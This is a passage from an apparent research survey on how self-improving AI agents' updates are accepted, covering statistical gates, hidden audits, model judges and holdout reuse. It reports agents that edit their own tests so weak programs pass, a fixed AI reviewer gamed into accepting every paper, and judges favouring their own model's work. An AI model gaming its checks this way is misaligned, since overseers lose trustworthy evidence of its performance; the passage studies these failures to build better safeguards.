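Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine instead limits the chance of any false acceptance during the whole run. It starts with a total error budget δ, such as 5%, and gives the k-th test a share α_k, with the shares adding up to no more than δ. The chance of at least one false acceptance cannot exceed the sum of the chances for the individual tests, so it is at most δ. This bound holds even if the tests are not independent and the proposer learns from every earlier result.

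If the number of tests is known, each can have an equal share. An open-ended run needs shares that shrink fast enough for an infinite series to stay within the budget. Wu and colleagues suggest δ/(k(k + 1)), among other schedules. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, uses

α_k = δ / (Z × k × log²(k + 1)),

where Z ≈ 3.39 makes the shares add up to exactly δ. With a 5% budget, the schedules compare as follows. The number after each level is how many straight gains the exact paired test would then require.

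| Test | Equal shares of 100 | δ/(k(k + 1)) | Sengupta's schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.05%, 11 gains | 2.5%, 6 gains | 3.1%, 6 gains |
| 10th | 0.05%, 11 gains | 0.045%, 12 gains | 0.026%, 12 gains |
| 100th | 0.05%, 11 gains | 0.0005%, 18 gains | 0.0007%, 18 gains |

Wu and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the gate sets α_k before receiving any results, counts rejected and interrupted tests as well as successful ones, and never resets the count when the loop restarts. Each test must also be valid given everything that happened before it. Testing on new tasks drawn after the candidate is fixed satisfies this condition, but testing on a selection set that the proposer has been adapting to generally does not.

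The main drawback is missed improvements. In one of their calculations, with up to 512 observations per test, the chance of accepting a modest real improvement was 28.7% at the 5% level and only 4.6% at the stricter level allotted to the tenth test. Their choice of bet size was partly responsible for the lower figure, but no test at that stricter level could have exceeded 14.6% with the same number of observations.

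Their simulations suggest that controlling false acceptances across the whole run may not be worthwhile. In four synthetic settings, each with 2,000 runs of 40 rounds, the shared budget reduced the proportion of runs with any false acceptance from 3–4% to under 0.3%. But at least 98.7% of the reduction came from avoiding changes with no effect, and the agents ended with lower scores than under an ordinary 5% test for each candidate. In a separate experiment on numerical integration, the quick screening test alone led to at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of runs at one accuracy setting. Adding a proper confirmation test removed all of these false acceptances, whether or not the tests shared a budget.

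Wu and colleagues also ran the full procedure on an image classifier. The first candidate was right on 3,941 images that the incumbent got wrong, and wrong on 954 that the incumbent got right, so the gate accepted it. The gate rejected the next candidate, which had 401 gains and 405 regressions, although its score on the development images had risen by 0.4 points. On separate audit images, the accepted candidate improved by 12 points and the rejected one by 0.04. These two decisions show that the procedure can be carried out, but they are too few to establish its error rate over a long run. In the current version of the paper, Wu and colleagues no longer count several earlier training runs as certified improvements, because the reported evidence doesn't support that label.

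Sengupta tries to extend the guarantee to agents whose updates change the tasks they will face. His gate calculates a lower confidence bound on the candidate's gain and subtracts a penalty for how far the update shifts the distribution of rewards. It accepts the candidate if the result is no worse than a small tolerated loss. The confidence bound and the budget schedule rest on published theorems, but Sengupta says the guarantee is unproven when the agent writes its own proposals and its updates change its environment. The penalty requires a reliable bound on how strongly updates shift the distribution, and his check for drift comes from a setting where the drift has outside causes. He also left this gate out of the live coding runs to save time, so there is no direct evidence of how it performs in practice.

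Gao and colleagues relax the goal instead. Their gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted updates that are bad. Each acceptance raises the error level available to later tests, which makes it easier to keep accepting good updates late in a run. A language model also assigns more of the budget to promising candidates, and the guarantee holds even if the model's judgments are poor. However, the guarantee relies on an assumption about how much reusing validation tasks inflates scores, and Gao and colleagues have no method for estimating the right correction from data.

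In experiments, an average of 2.8% of the updates TRUST accepted were not improvements, compared with 45.6% for a greedy gate. TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker. With the settings used in these experiments, it only caps the expected share of accepted updates that lose 10 points or more at 30%. Two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted three updates between them in 60 runs.

### The Two-Gate rule

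A different approach is to set separate requirements for the tasks that the incumbent fails and those it already handles. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, propose a rule with two thresholds:

- the candidate's improvement on tasks the incumbent failed must add at least τ to the overall score;
- its average change on tasks the incumbent handled, in either direction, must be at most δ.

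If the incumbent fails a share Z of tasks, changes of size δ on the rest could lower the overall score by (1 − Z) × δ. The gain τ must exceed this possible loss. Because the gate has only estimates of all three quantities, it also subtracts their error bounds, ε_L for the gain, ε_D for the change and ε_Z for the failure rate. It accepts only if both thresholds are met and the remaining margin is positive:

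τ − ε_L − (1 − Z + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D) > 0.

Suppose the incumbent fails 40% of tasks and the rule allows an average change of 5 points on the rest. With perfect measurement, the candidate would have to gain more than 0.6 × 5 = 3 points from the failed tasks. If each estimate may be off by 3 points, the requirement rises to 8 points, 5 of which compensate for measurement error.

Cai and colleagues prove that the chance of accepting a candidate whose true gain is below the calculated margin is at most a chosen error level. If the error levels for all steps fit within a total budget, then with high probability the final agent is better than the first by at least the sum of the margins at each acceptance. The proofs assume that the tasks represent what users will ask for, and that the gate collects new reference results for the incumbent after each update.

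The rule can also block improvements to a good agent, because it treats the whole allowance δ as a possible loss even if the candidate breaks nothing. In the simplest case, where every task is either solved or failed, a 5-point allowance prevents the rule from approving any update to an agent that already solves more than about 95% of tasks. Cai and colleagues remove this obstacle by subtracting the candidate's own measured losses instead. But they show that, in the worst case, the number of runs needed to confirm an improvement still grows at least in inverse proportion to the gap between the incumbent's score and a perfect score.

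Their experiment used a related rule based on confidence bounds. Agents generated 288 modifications to a harness for data-science programming. The gate tested them on 48 tasks in each of four contexts and approved two. On separate audit tasks, 26 to 39% of the modifications, depending on how they were generated, appeared to meet the same target. These percentages don't show how many were real improvements, because the uncertainty intervals were wide and the target was loose. It allowed changes of up to 50 points on previously solved tasks, which guarantees an overall gain only if the incumbent fails more than 90% of the time.

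One rejected modification provides clearer evidence of a missed improvement. On the validation tasks, it appeared to gain 14.6 points from earlier failures, but its lower confidence bound was 3.8 points, below the required 5. Repeated runs on the audit tasks later supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points.

### Do stricter gates lead to better agents?

SAGE's higher final score in all 20 settings is the best result reported for any of these gates, but other studies have not found the same advantage. Hu and Tang's stricter rules did no better than greedy acceptance. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, the greedy gate finished ahead of PACE in four of six settings. The average gains across all six were 23.6 points for greedy acceptance, 22.4 for PACE and 24.8 for TRUST. With five runs per setting, these averages are too close to rank the gates with any confidence.

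SAGE may have done better because it penalizes regressions separately, unlike the other gates in these comparisons. Wang and colleagues also tested a version without the significance test, and it produced 6.2 of the 8.7 points. If that version weighted gains and regressions equally, it would be identical to the greedy gate unless the cap on broken tasks took effect. Most of SAGE's advantage therefore seems to come from the extra weight it gives regressions, and less from filtering out luck.

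But this explanation doesn't fit all of the results. If avoiding regressions were the reason, SAGE should help most where the greedy gate breaks the most tasks. On SpreadsheetBench, the greedy gate broke 17% of solved tasks on average and SAGE broke none, yet SAGE's final scores were only 2.6 points higher. On SearchQA, the greedy gate broke 4%, and SAGE's advantage was 6 points. With one of the models, GLM-5.2, the two gates had the same regression rate on SearchQA, and SAGE still finished 8.4 points ahead.

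Tuning may account for part of the difference, since SAGE had three parameters to adjust and the greedy gate had none. Chance alone is unlikely to produce 20 wins out of 20, but it could have made the average advantage look larger than it is.

The studies that found little difference may have done so because final scores often depend on a few large improvements, which almost any gate will accept. PACE accepted only 4 to 16% of the real improvements in Gao and colleagues' runs, while the greedy gate accepted 38 to 60%. PACE still gained nearly as much, so the many small updates it rejected evidently made little difference. The greedy agents had typically lost 3 to 8 points from an earlier peak at some stage, so they could also look good or bad depending on when the researchers stopped the run. I would want to see SAGE's result repeated over several runs, with the parameter values reported,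 before relying on it. The evidence that statistical gates reduce false acceptances is much stronger than the evidence that they produce better final agents.

### How much evidence to demand

A 5% error level does not mean that 5% of accepted updates are false. The share also depends on how many proposals are good to begin with, and on the gate's power, which is its chance of accepting a real improvement. Suppose 10% of proposals are real improvements, the power is 50% and the error level is 5%. Out of 1,000 proposals:

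- 100 are real improvements, and the gate accepts 50 of them;
- 900 are worthless, and the gate accepts 45 of them.

So 45 of the 95 accepted updates, or about 47%, are false. If half of all proposals were real improvements, only 9% of the updates accepted by the same gate would be false. A base rate of 10% is not especially pessimistic, since it lies within the range Hu and Tang measured for later rewrites.

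The same calculation for the gates in the earlier tables, if every real improvement is worth 5 points and the other proposals have no effect, gives:

| Gate | Worthless updates accepted | Real improvements accepted | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, 40 tasks | 387 of 900 | 70 of 100 | 85% |
| Exact test, 40 tasks | 18 of 900 | 9 of 100 | 67% |
| Greedy, 400 tasks | 432 of 900 | 99 of 100 | 81% |
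| Exact test, 400 tasks | 36 of 900 | 70 of 100 | 34% |

On 40 tasks, the exact test accepts very few worthless updates, but they still make up two thirds of what it accepts because it misses nearly all the real improvements. A stricter error level would make it miss even more. Testing on more tasks is more useful because it increases the test's power. Another option, which requires less testing, is to retest only the accepted updates on fresh tasks. In the example with 50% power, a second test of the 95 accepted updates would keep 25 real improvements and about two worthless updates. This cuts the worthless share to 8% but loses another 25 real improvements.

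A statistically convincing improvement can also be too small to matter. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore sets a minimum useful gain. The lower confidence bound must reach this minimum on at least one primary measure, after a further deduction for possible evaluator error. On each protected measure, the bound must not fall below a tolerated loss. Under this rule, a candidate with a large measured gain on a small sample remains inconclusive. I think "inconclusive" is a better label than "rejected" because more testing might change the decision.

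How strict to be should depend on what a mistake costs. Let G be the benefit of adopting a real improvement and L the loss from adopting a false one, including the cost of finding the problem and undoing it. If p is the probability that the candidate is a real improvement, adopting it is worthwhile when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, or equivalently when

p > L / (G + L).

If accepting a false improvement does as much harm as accepting a real one does good, the probability that the improvement is real must exceed 50% to justify accepting it. This threshold rises to 90% if the harm is nine times the benefit, and falls to 10% if the harm is a ninth of the benefit.

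If 10% of candidates are real improvements, passing a gate with 50% power and a 5% false-positive rate raises the probability that a candidate is one of them to 53%. That is barely enough to justify accepting it when the loss from a bad change equals the benefit of a good one. Reaching 90% with the same power would require a false-positive rate of about 0.6%. But when the loss is only a ninth of the benefit, the candidate breaks even before any test, so almost any favourable evidence justifies trying it.

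How much harm a mistake does depends heavily on whether the update can be reversed. Wang and colleagues justify SAGE's caution by calling accepted edits irreversible. That description seems too strong for a skill document, since a developer can restore the old file in seconds. A loose threshold is therefore reasonable inside a research loop. The same edit needs much stronger evidence if the agent is about to send payments or delete records, because restoring the file won't undo those actions.

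## Can the agent's own tests and judges vouch for its update?

A statistical gate can show that a candidate passes more tests than the incumbent, but not that the tests measure the right thing. If the proposer wrote the tests, or the same model judges the results, a candidate can do well on any number of them and still be worse than the incumbent.

This can happen without any intent to cheat. Suppose an agent often misreads dates on invoices, and the proposer writes a new date parser with 50 tests. The proposer assumes that 03/04 means 3 April, but the customers write the month first. The parser and the tests' expected answers share this mistake, so the candidate passes all 50 tests but still misreads the customers' dates. More tests based on the same assumption would not reveal the problem.

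Tests can also become easier over time. An agent that edits both its program and its tests can raise its score by improving the program, testing on simpler cases or lowering the pass mark. Improving the program is usually the hardest of these, so a loop that keeps any edit that passes will tend to make the tests easier, even if each edit looked like sensible maintenance at the time.

### Programs that pass their own tests and lose the game

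In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write programs to play five Atari games. Each run began with a weak program and a few tests. In each of ten rounds, the model read the code and the test results, then edited both the program and the tests. The researchers recorded a self-score between 0 and 1 from the agent's own tests. They also measured the program's real score over 30 complete games that the agent never saw, with altered dynamics such as controls that sometimes repeat the previous action.

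With no protection against bad edits, all 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, but in 15 of them the final program played worse than random moves. Six of these 15 were Pong programs that scored −21, the lowest possible result and only slightly below the random-play average of −20.7. The other nine fell further below random play. GPT-5.5 had a perfect self-score in all five games, although its programs lost at Pong by the maximum margin and scored zero in Seaquest.

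Some gap was inevitable, because the agents could not write tests for altered dynamics they didn't know about. A self-score of 1 also means only that the program passed the tests the agent chose to write, which may have been undemanding. For an acceptance decision, it matters more whether the self-score falls when an update does damage. In one run of Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, it did not. The real score rose to 17.6, dropped to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the program passed nearly all of the agent's tests throughout.

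Guo and colleagues distinguish agents that never find a good strategy from agents that find one and remove it in a later edit. A gate should stop an agent from removing a working strategy, but it can't do much for an agent that never finds one.

### Stricter rules for self-written tests

The researchers then compared six ways of accepting updates in Breakout, with three runs per model:

- **No protection:** every valid edit takes effect.
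- **Stricter tests only:** the agent may strengthen its tests but not weaken them.
- **Beat a baseline:** the candidate has to outperform a trivial program on the agent's tests.
- **Own-test gate:** the agent's tests decide, and the loop keeps the old program and tests after a rejection.
- **SEAL:** a hidden audit decides, and the agent learns only whether it passed.
- **Revealed audit:** the same audit decides, but the agent also sees its scores.

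The average real scores at the end were as follows.

| Model | No protection | Stricter tests only | Beat a baseline | Own-test gate | SEAL | Revealed audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
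| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | timed out | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

Requiring stricter tests, or a win over a baseline, left four of the six models with lower scores than no protection. Neither rule compares the candidate with the version it would replace. An agent can make its tests stricter on cases that hardly matter, or beat a trivial program while playing much worse than the current version.

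### What visible evidence can reveal

Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a gate may fail if it relies only on evidence the agent can see. Let α be its false rejection rate and β its false acceptance rate. Let P₊ be the distribution of everything visible to the agent when an update does no harm, and P₋ the distribution when it does. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋).

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. In the proof, acceptance is the event that the evidence falls within some set of outcomes. This event has probability 1 − α for harmless updates and β for harmful ones, so the difference, 1 − α − β, cannot exceed TV.

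If good and bad updates look alike to the gate, no rule can reliably tell them apart. Suppose the gate relies only on whether the program passes all its own tests, and 98% of harmless updates and 95% of harmful ones pass. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.03, so the false rejection and false acceptance rates add up to at least 97% under any rule. Accepting only the updates that pass would reject 2% of harmless updates and accept 95% of harmful ones. A different rule can lower one of these rates only by raising the other.

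Self-written tests can still be useful under this inequality. If harmful updates usually make the program crash, even a crude test will separate them from the rest. The distributions also cover all the visible evidence, so a gate that reads the code may detect differences that the pass rate doesn't show. An outside test helps to the extent that it makes good and bad updates easier to tell apart, and an outsider can also write an uninformative test.

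### SEAL's hidden audit

SEAL, the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, adds an audit that the agent can't write or inspect. It runs candidate and incumbent on a fixed set of hidden games, separate from those used to measure the real score. Ordinary code does the scoring, with no model as judge. If b is the incumbent's average score and c is the candidate's, SEAL accepts the candidate when

c ≥ b − max(δ_min, ρ|b|).

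Here δ_min is a minimum allowance and ρ is a percentage allowance. If b is 20, ρ is 10% and δ_min is 1, the candidate needs at least 18. SEAL is therefore more lenient than a greedy gate, because it accepts updates that have no effect or cause small losses. It is meant only to block clear regressions.

After a rejection, the loop keeps the old program and tests. The agent can still use its own tests for debugging, but it learns from the audit only whether each proposal was accepted or rejected. This makes it harder to tailor the next proposal to the audit, although information from these one-bit answers can accumulate over many rounds.

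SEAL beat the unprotected loop for all six models in Breakout. Across three other games and four models, its final score was higher in nine of 12 comparisons, equal in two and slightly lower in one. One of the nine is doubtful because Guo and colleagues give GPT-5.5's unprotected score in Ms. Pac-Man as 879 in one table and 779 in another, and SEAL's 801 beats only the lower figure.

Hiding the audit scores seemed to help, but three runs per model are too few to estimate the benefit. The hidden version did better than the revealed one for five models and equally well for the sixth, but all five differences were smaller than SEAL's half-range, which is half the gap between its best and worst runs. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, for example, averaged 35.1 with the scores hidden and 12.7 with them revealed, and the hidden version's half-range was 26. Hiding the scores is still an easy and sensible precaution.

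### How much comes from keeping the old version

Unlike the unprotected loop, SEAL uses outside evidence and can keep the old version. The own-test gate can keep the old version but has no outside evidence, so its results help separate the two effects. In the main comparison, however, the number of proposals could differ between conditions, so some of the gains may have come from extra search. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison in Breakout, with four models and the same number of proposals under each condition.

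| | No protection | Own-test gate | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final real score | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Loss from the run's peak | 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Rejections per run | 0 | 4 | 6.8 |

On average, the own-test gate achieved 6.2 points of SEAL's 7.7-point gain, or about 80%, and the outside audit added the other 1.5. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the own-test gate finished slightly ahead of SEAL. Peak scores were similar under all three conditions, so the gates helped mainly by preserving good programs that the unprotected loop overwrote.

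However, the own-test gate did no better than the unprotected loop in the main comparison, where it averaged about 10 points across the five models that finished. With this gate, GPT-5.5 scored 7.2 in the main comparison and 19.9 in the smaller one. The difference may be due to the number of proposals or to chance. A useful control would be a gate that rejects updates at random, as often as SEAL does, and keeps the old version after each rejection. If the random gate did as well as the own-test gate, the agent's tests would be contributing little beyond occasionally stopping the edits.

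The hidden audit also led SEAL to accept a harmful update. In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an update raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the real score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL accepted it, then rejected all 19 later candidates because their audit scores were much lower. The program's real score stayed at 13.8, which was better than the 12.2 at the end of the unprotected run but well below the 17.6 it had already reached. The audit was independent of the agent, but it used only a small sample of games.

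### Do model judges favour their own work?

No program can fully score a travel plan or a research report, so developers often use a language model to judge such work. The judge may be the model that produced the update, or a closely related one. It might then favour work like its own, a bias researchers call self-preference.

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) had four models judge conversations in which AI agents handled customer complaints. After adjusting for how each judge used the rating scale, the paper found that all four most favored agents from their own model family. The effect was strongest for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, and much smaller for GPT-5.

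Some of this preference may be for a familiar style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that both writing style and the judge's training data influence the bias, although its reference judgments also came from language models. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed style as a factor by having ten models judge sets of story requirements that they or other models had picked from a shared list. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made a selection. Scores rose when a label attributed the selection to the judge and fell when it named another model, whether or not the label was true.

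Hiding who proposed an update is therefore an easy improvement, but other things can still sway a judge. Agents usually report on their own work, and a judge that reads the report may trust it too much. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a similar problem with judges that can inspect the system directly. Two judges checked the same database migration, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also received a false warning from an earlier screening, and it failed the run with a score of 0.70, while the other gave 0.99. This is a single example, and the warning made the judge too harsh, but a proposer's confident summary could plausibly make a judge too lenient in the same way.

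### Shared errors

A judge with no preference for its own work can still repeat the proposer's mistakes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine benchmarks, with one model solving problems and another checking the answers. They measured the checker's value by its gain:

gain = share of approved answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

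A checker that rarely rejects correct answers can still be of little use if it also approves most wrong ones. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and the checker approves 95% of its correct answers. If the checker also approves 80% of wrong answers, 64% of approved answers are correct, a gain of 4 points over the solver alone. If it approves only 30% of wrong answers, 83% of approved answers are correct, a gain of 23 points.

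Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in a different family. The gain shrank as the solver's and checker's answers became more similar. Better solvers also approved more wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Self-checking may help less partly because newer models already check their work while solving, which leaves fewer errors for another check by the same model to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers but in only 1–2% of those from older models.

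Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although they had no publicly known connection. More accurate models also tended to agree more often when both were wrong, so better judges may be less independent of one another.

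Adding more judges doesn't solve this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions, and the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always pick that answer.

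*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If k judges have equally large errors with correlation r, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

At a correlation of r = 0.77, three judges provide as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number provide no more than 1.3. Earlier research on other questions found that correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three forecasters provide as much information as about 2.1 independent ones. Correlations may differ for judging agent updates, so a developer relying on several models should measure their shared errors on that task.

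### Giving the gate a separate role

*HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to propose changes to a harness and a separate gate agent to inspect them. The gate agent looks for training questions and answers copied into the harness and scores each edited file from 0 to 1 for this leakage. It rejects the update if any file scores above 0.8 or gains more than five new worked examples. The proposing agent receives the reason and can revise the update up to three times.

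An update that passes is then scored against known correct answers. It must do at least as well as the incumbent on the current batch of 40 tasks and lose no more than 2.5 points (one task) on either of the two previous batches. The current batch is weak evidence because the proposer wrote the update in response to failures on those same tasks. The best accepted version is later chosen using a separate validation set.

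Removing the inspection for leaked answers and excess examples reduced final accuracy from 86.9% to 80.1% on a set of questions about telecom networks. This suggests that inspection can catch problems that don't show up in performance on familiar tasks, although Jiang and colleagues report no repeat runs for this comparison. They say that isolating the gate agent prevents self-serving evaluation, but they don't say that it uses a different model from the proposer. If both agents use the same model, isolation may remove the bias toward approving the update, but the gate agent will still miss the same kinds of errors as the proposer.

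Google follows a similar principle in a tool for improving agents. Melnyk and Dai (2026), in *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent*, say that whatever proposes a fix never grades it. A separate service scores the results, and a person approves the changes. But in their example, the coding agent that proposes fixes to a travel planner also chooses the metrics, writes a new grading rubric and generates 25 test conversations with a simulator. The agent therefore doesn't score its own fixes, but it still decides much of what is tested and how it is graded. Over one cycle, the share of conversations in which the planner ignored a user's change of plan fell from 21% to 5%, a difference of about three conversations. Melnyk and Dai call the scores a directional signal, not ground truth, and recommend using real user data once it is available.

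### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

A fixed judge has a different weakness, because agents can learn to satisfy it without improving further. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) saw this in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, when an agent wrote research papers for a fixed AI reviewer. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the validation set, although human reviewers had accepted only half the papers in the reference data.

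Their system therefore lets judges evolve along with the agents they judge. It divides the search into epochs. During each epoch, one frozen judge scores all the agents' work, while the system tests new versions of the judge on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with human decisions or executable test results. At the end of the epoch, a new version replaces the current judge only if it does better on the anchor. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old judge, since scores from different judges can't be combined fairly.

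The system compares judges by a cautious estimate of their accuracy, the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, where S and F are the judge's successes and failures on the anchor. A judge that gets 8 of 10 examples right scores 0.53, while one that gets 80 of 100 right scores 0.73. This makes it harder for a judge to be promoted because of a few lucky answers.

The anchor doesn't correct every bias. A reviewer evolved in the baseline system accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. To counter this, Iacob and colleagues gave new reviewers credit for rejecting AI papers that their predecessor had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates, but it agreed with human decisions 80% of the time, compared with 88% for the lenient reviewer. This extra test has no ground truth and rewards rejection whether or not a paper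 was good, so similar acceptance rates don't establish that the reviewer judges AI papers correctly.

The results for the writing agents have a related weakness. All four AI reviewers accepted more papers from the new system's writer than from the baseline's. Their standards clearly differed, with acceptance rates for the baseline's papers ranging from 1% to 64%, but their agreement on the ranking is more useful for comparing a candidate with an incumbent. However, all four used GPT-5.5 and may have liked the same superficial features.

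In coding, executable tests allow a more direct check on the judges. The system's best coding agent passed 23 of 28 held-out tasks on the DeepSWE benchmark (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for the baseline. The evolved code reviewer probably contributed little to this gain, because the best coder appeared before the last reviewer took over, and every earlier reviewer approved more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests. Promotion on ground truth eventually produced a more discerning reviewer, which approved only 21% of failing patches, but it also approved just 35% of passing ones and so could not replace the tests.

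Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor limits what the judges can achieve. A good anchor keeps the judges accurate on the decisions it covers, but a biased one can make them worse with every promotion.

### When another judge adds independent evidence

The value of a second judge depends on how often it catches the first judge's mistakes. Suppose half of all updates are good, and a judge approves 90% of good updates and 30% of bad ones. Its approval raises the probability that an update is good from 50% to 75%. Approval from a second judge with the same error rates raises the probability to 90% if the two judges make errors independently, but leaves it at 75% if they always agree.

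A different model therefore adds evidence when it rejects some of the bad updates that the first one approves. Developers can test this on past updates with known results. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable measure for questions with definite answers. Among cases where at least one of two models is wrong, it counts how often both give the same wrong answer. Choosing a model from another company or changing the prompt is a poor substitute for this measurement.

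A person adds evidence by knowing or checking something the models have missed. In the invoice example, another model might also read 03/04 as 3 April, but someone who works with the customers would probably notice the mistake. That person has to look at actual invoices, because the proposer's summary would contain the same wrong assumption, and approval based only on that summary would mostly show that it was convincing.

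Executable ground truth is usually the strongest evidence where it exists, provided the proposer didn't write it. A set of old invoices with confirmed dates would expose the faulty parser, whichever model ran the comparison. *Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026) takes this approach, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both agent and judge. Experts write code that computes the correct figures, and the judge checks the agent's answer against them fact by fact, which leaves little room for stylistic bias. The method still depends on the experts' code being complete and correct. If all the old invoices came from customers who write the day first, the faulty parser would pass that test too.

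## How long does a held-out audit stay valid?

A set of old invoices with confirmed dates provides strong evidence the first time a gate uses it, but weaker evidence by the twentieth, even if the proposer has never seen the invoices. Suppose the gate rejects an edit that simplifies the date parser and accepts one that adds a special case for Belgian customers. The proposer will probably write more special cases, whether the first one helped customers in general or only suited the few Belgian invoices in the set. Later candidates increasingly fit the invoices in this set, and their scores overstate how well they would do on new ones. This error arises because each candidate depends on earlier results from the same set, whereas the winner's curse needs only noise and a choice among candidates.

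### Counting the possible candidates

Suppose an audit has n hidden tasks and the gate returns one bit per candidate, accept or reject. For a candidate chosen without any information about the audit, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured success rate is off by more than ε:

P(|measured − true| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

After k answers, the next candidate is no longer independent of the audit tasks, so the inequality does not apply to it directly. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, get around this by counting. If we hold fixed everything else that influences the proposer, such as its training data and random seeds, the next candidate depends only on the answers so far. There are at most 2^k sequences of k one-bit answers, and therefore at most 2^k possible candidates. In principle, someone could list them all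 before looking at a single audit task, so the inequality holds for each one. The chance that it fails for at least one of them is no more than 2^k × 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to d, the error probability we are willing to accept, and solving for ε gives

ε = √((k ln 2 + ln(2/d)) / 2n).

If the gate returns the candidate's score instead, each answer has n + 1 possible values and ln(n + 1) replaces ln 2. With 500 tasks and 95% confidence, the possible error in the next candidate's score grows as follows.

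| Answers so far | Accept or reject only | Full score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 points | 6 points |
| 5 | 8 points | 19 points |
| 20 | 13 points | 36 points |
| 100 | 27 points | 79 points |

After 20 one-bit answers, the bound is as wide as it would be for a fresh set of 105 tasks. Dividing the 500 tasks into 20 fresh sets of 25 would be worse, because each set would have a possible error of 27 points. Reusing a large set can therefore be better, as long as the gate reveals very little about it.

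The bound describes a worst case, in which the proposer uses the answers to build the most misleading candidate they allow. Reusing the held-out set can inflate scores substantially even without that intent. In a simulation by Dwork and colleagues, the labels were random, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new data. An analyst picked variables that seemed to predict the label in 10,000 training examples, kept those that showed the same relationship in 10,000 held-out examples, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set because the analyst had already used that set to choose the variables.

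In other cases, heavy reuse has done little harm. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) examined a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a website for prediction competitions. Two hundred teams made 1,830 submissions and saw their scores on 3,600 photos, while Kaggle based the final ranking on another 8,400. For the leading submissions, the two sets of scores differed by no more than chance would explain.

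There is less evidence about agents. *RRSI* (2026) cites studies that, like Hu and Tang's, found substantial gaps between scores on selection tasks and scores on unseen tasks, but these gaps don't show how quickly a hidden audit stops being valid.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, Thresholdout, lets an analyst check results against a hidden set many times. It compares each result on the hidden set with the same result on a training set that the analyst can see freely. Applied to agents, it would work like this:

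1. The proposer submits a candidate, and the algorithm computes its success rate on both sets.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, plus some random noise, the algorithm returns the training score, which the proposer already knew.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden-set score with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget B.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

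The proposer therefore gets new numbers only when it has overfitted to the training tasks, and the noise keeps those numbers from revealing much about any single hidden task. Thresholdout guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true success rate until the budget runs out. This holds even if the number of questions grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided few of them draw on the budget. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

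An open-ended loop strains this method because the loop keeps adapting to its training tasks, and each overfitted candidate uses up part of the budget. Small test sets can also use up the budget through sampling error alone. If both sets have 500 tasks and the candidate solves about half of each, sampling error will make its two scores differ by more than 4 points about a fifth of the time. Since the tasks stay the same, later versions of the agent would tend to show the same gap and use up more of the budget.

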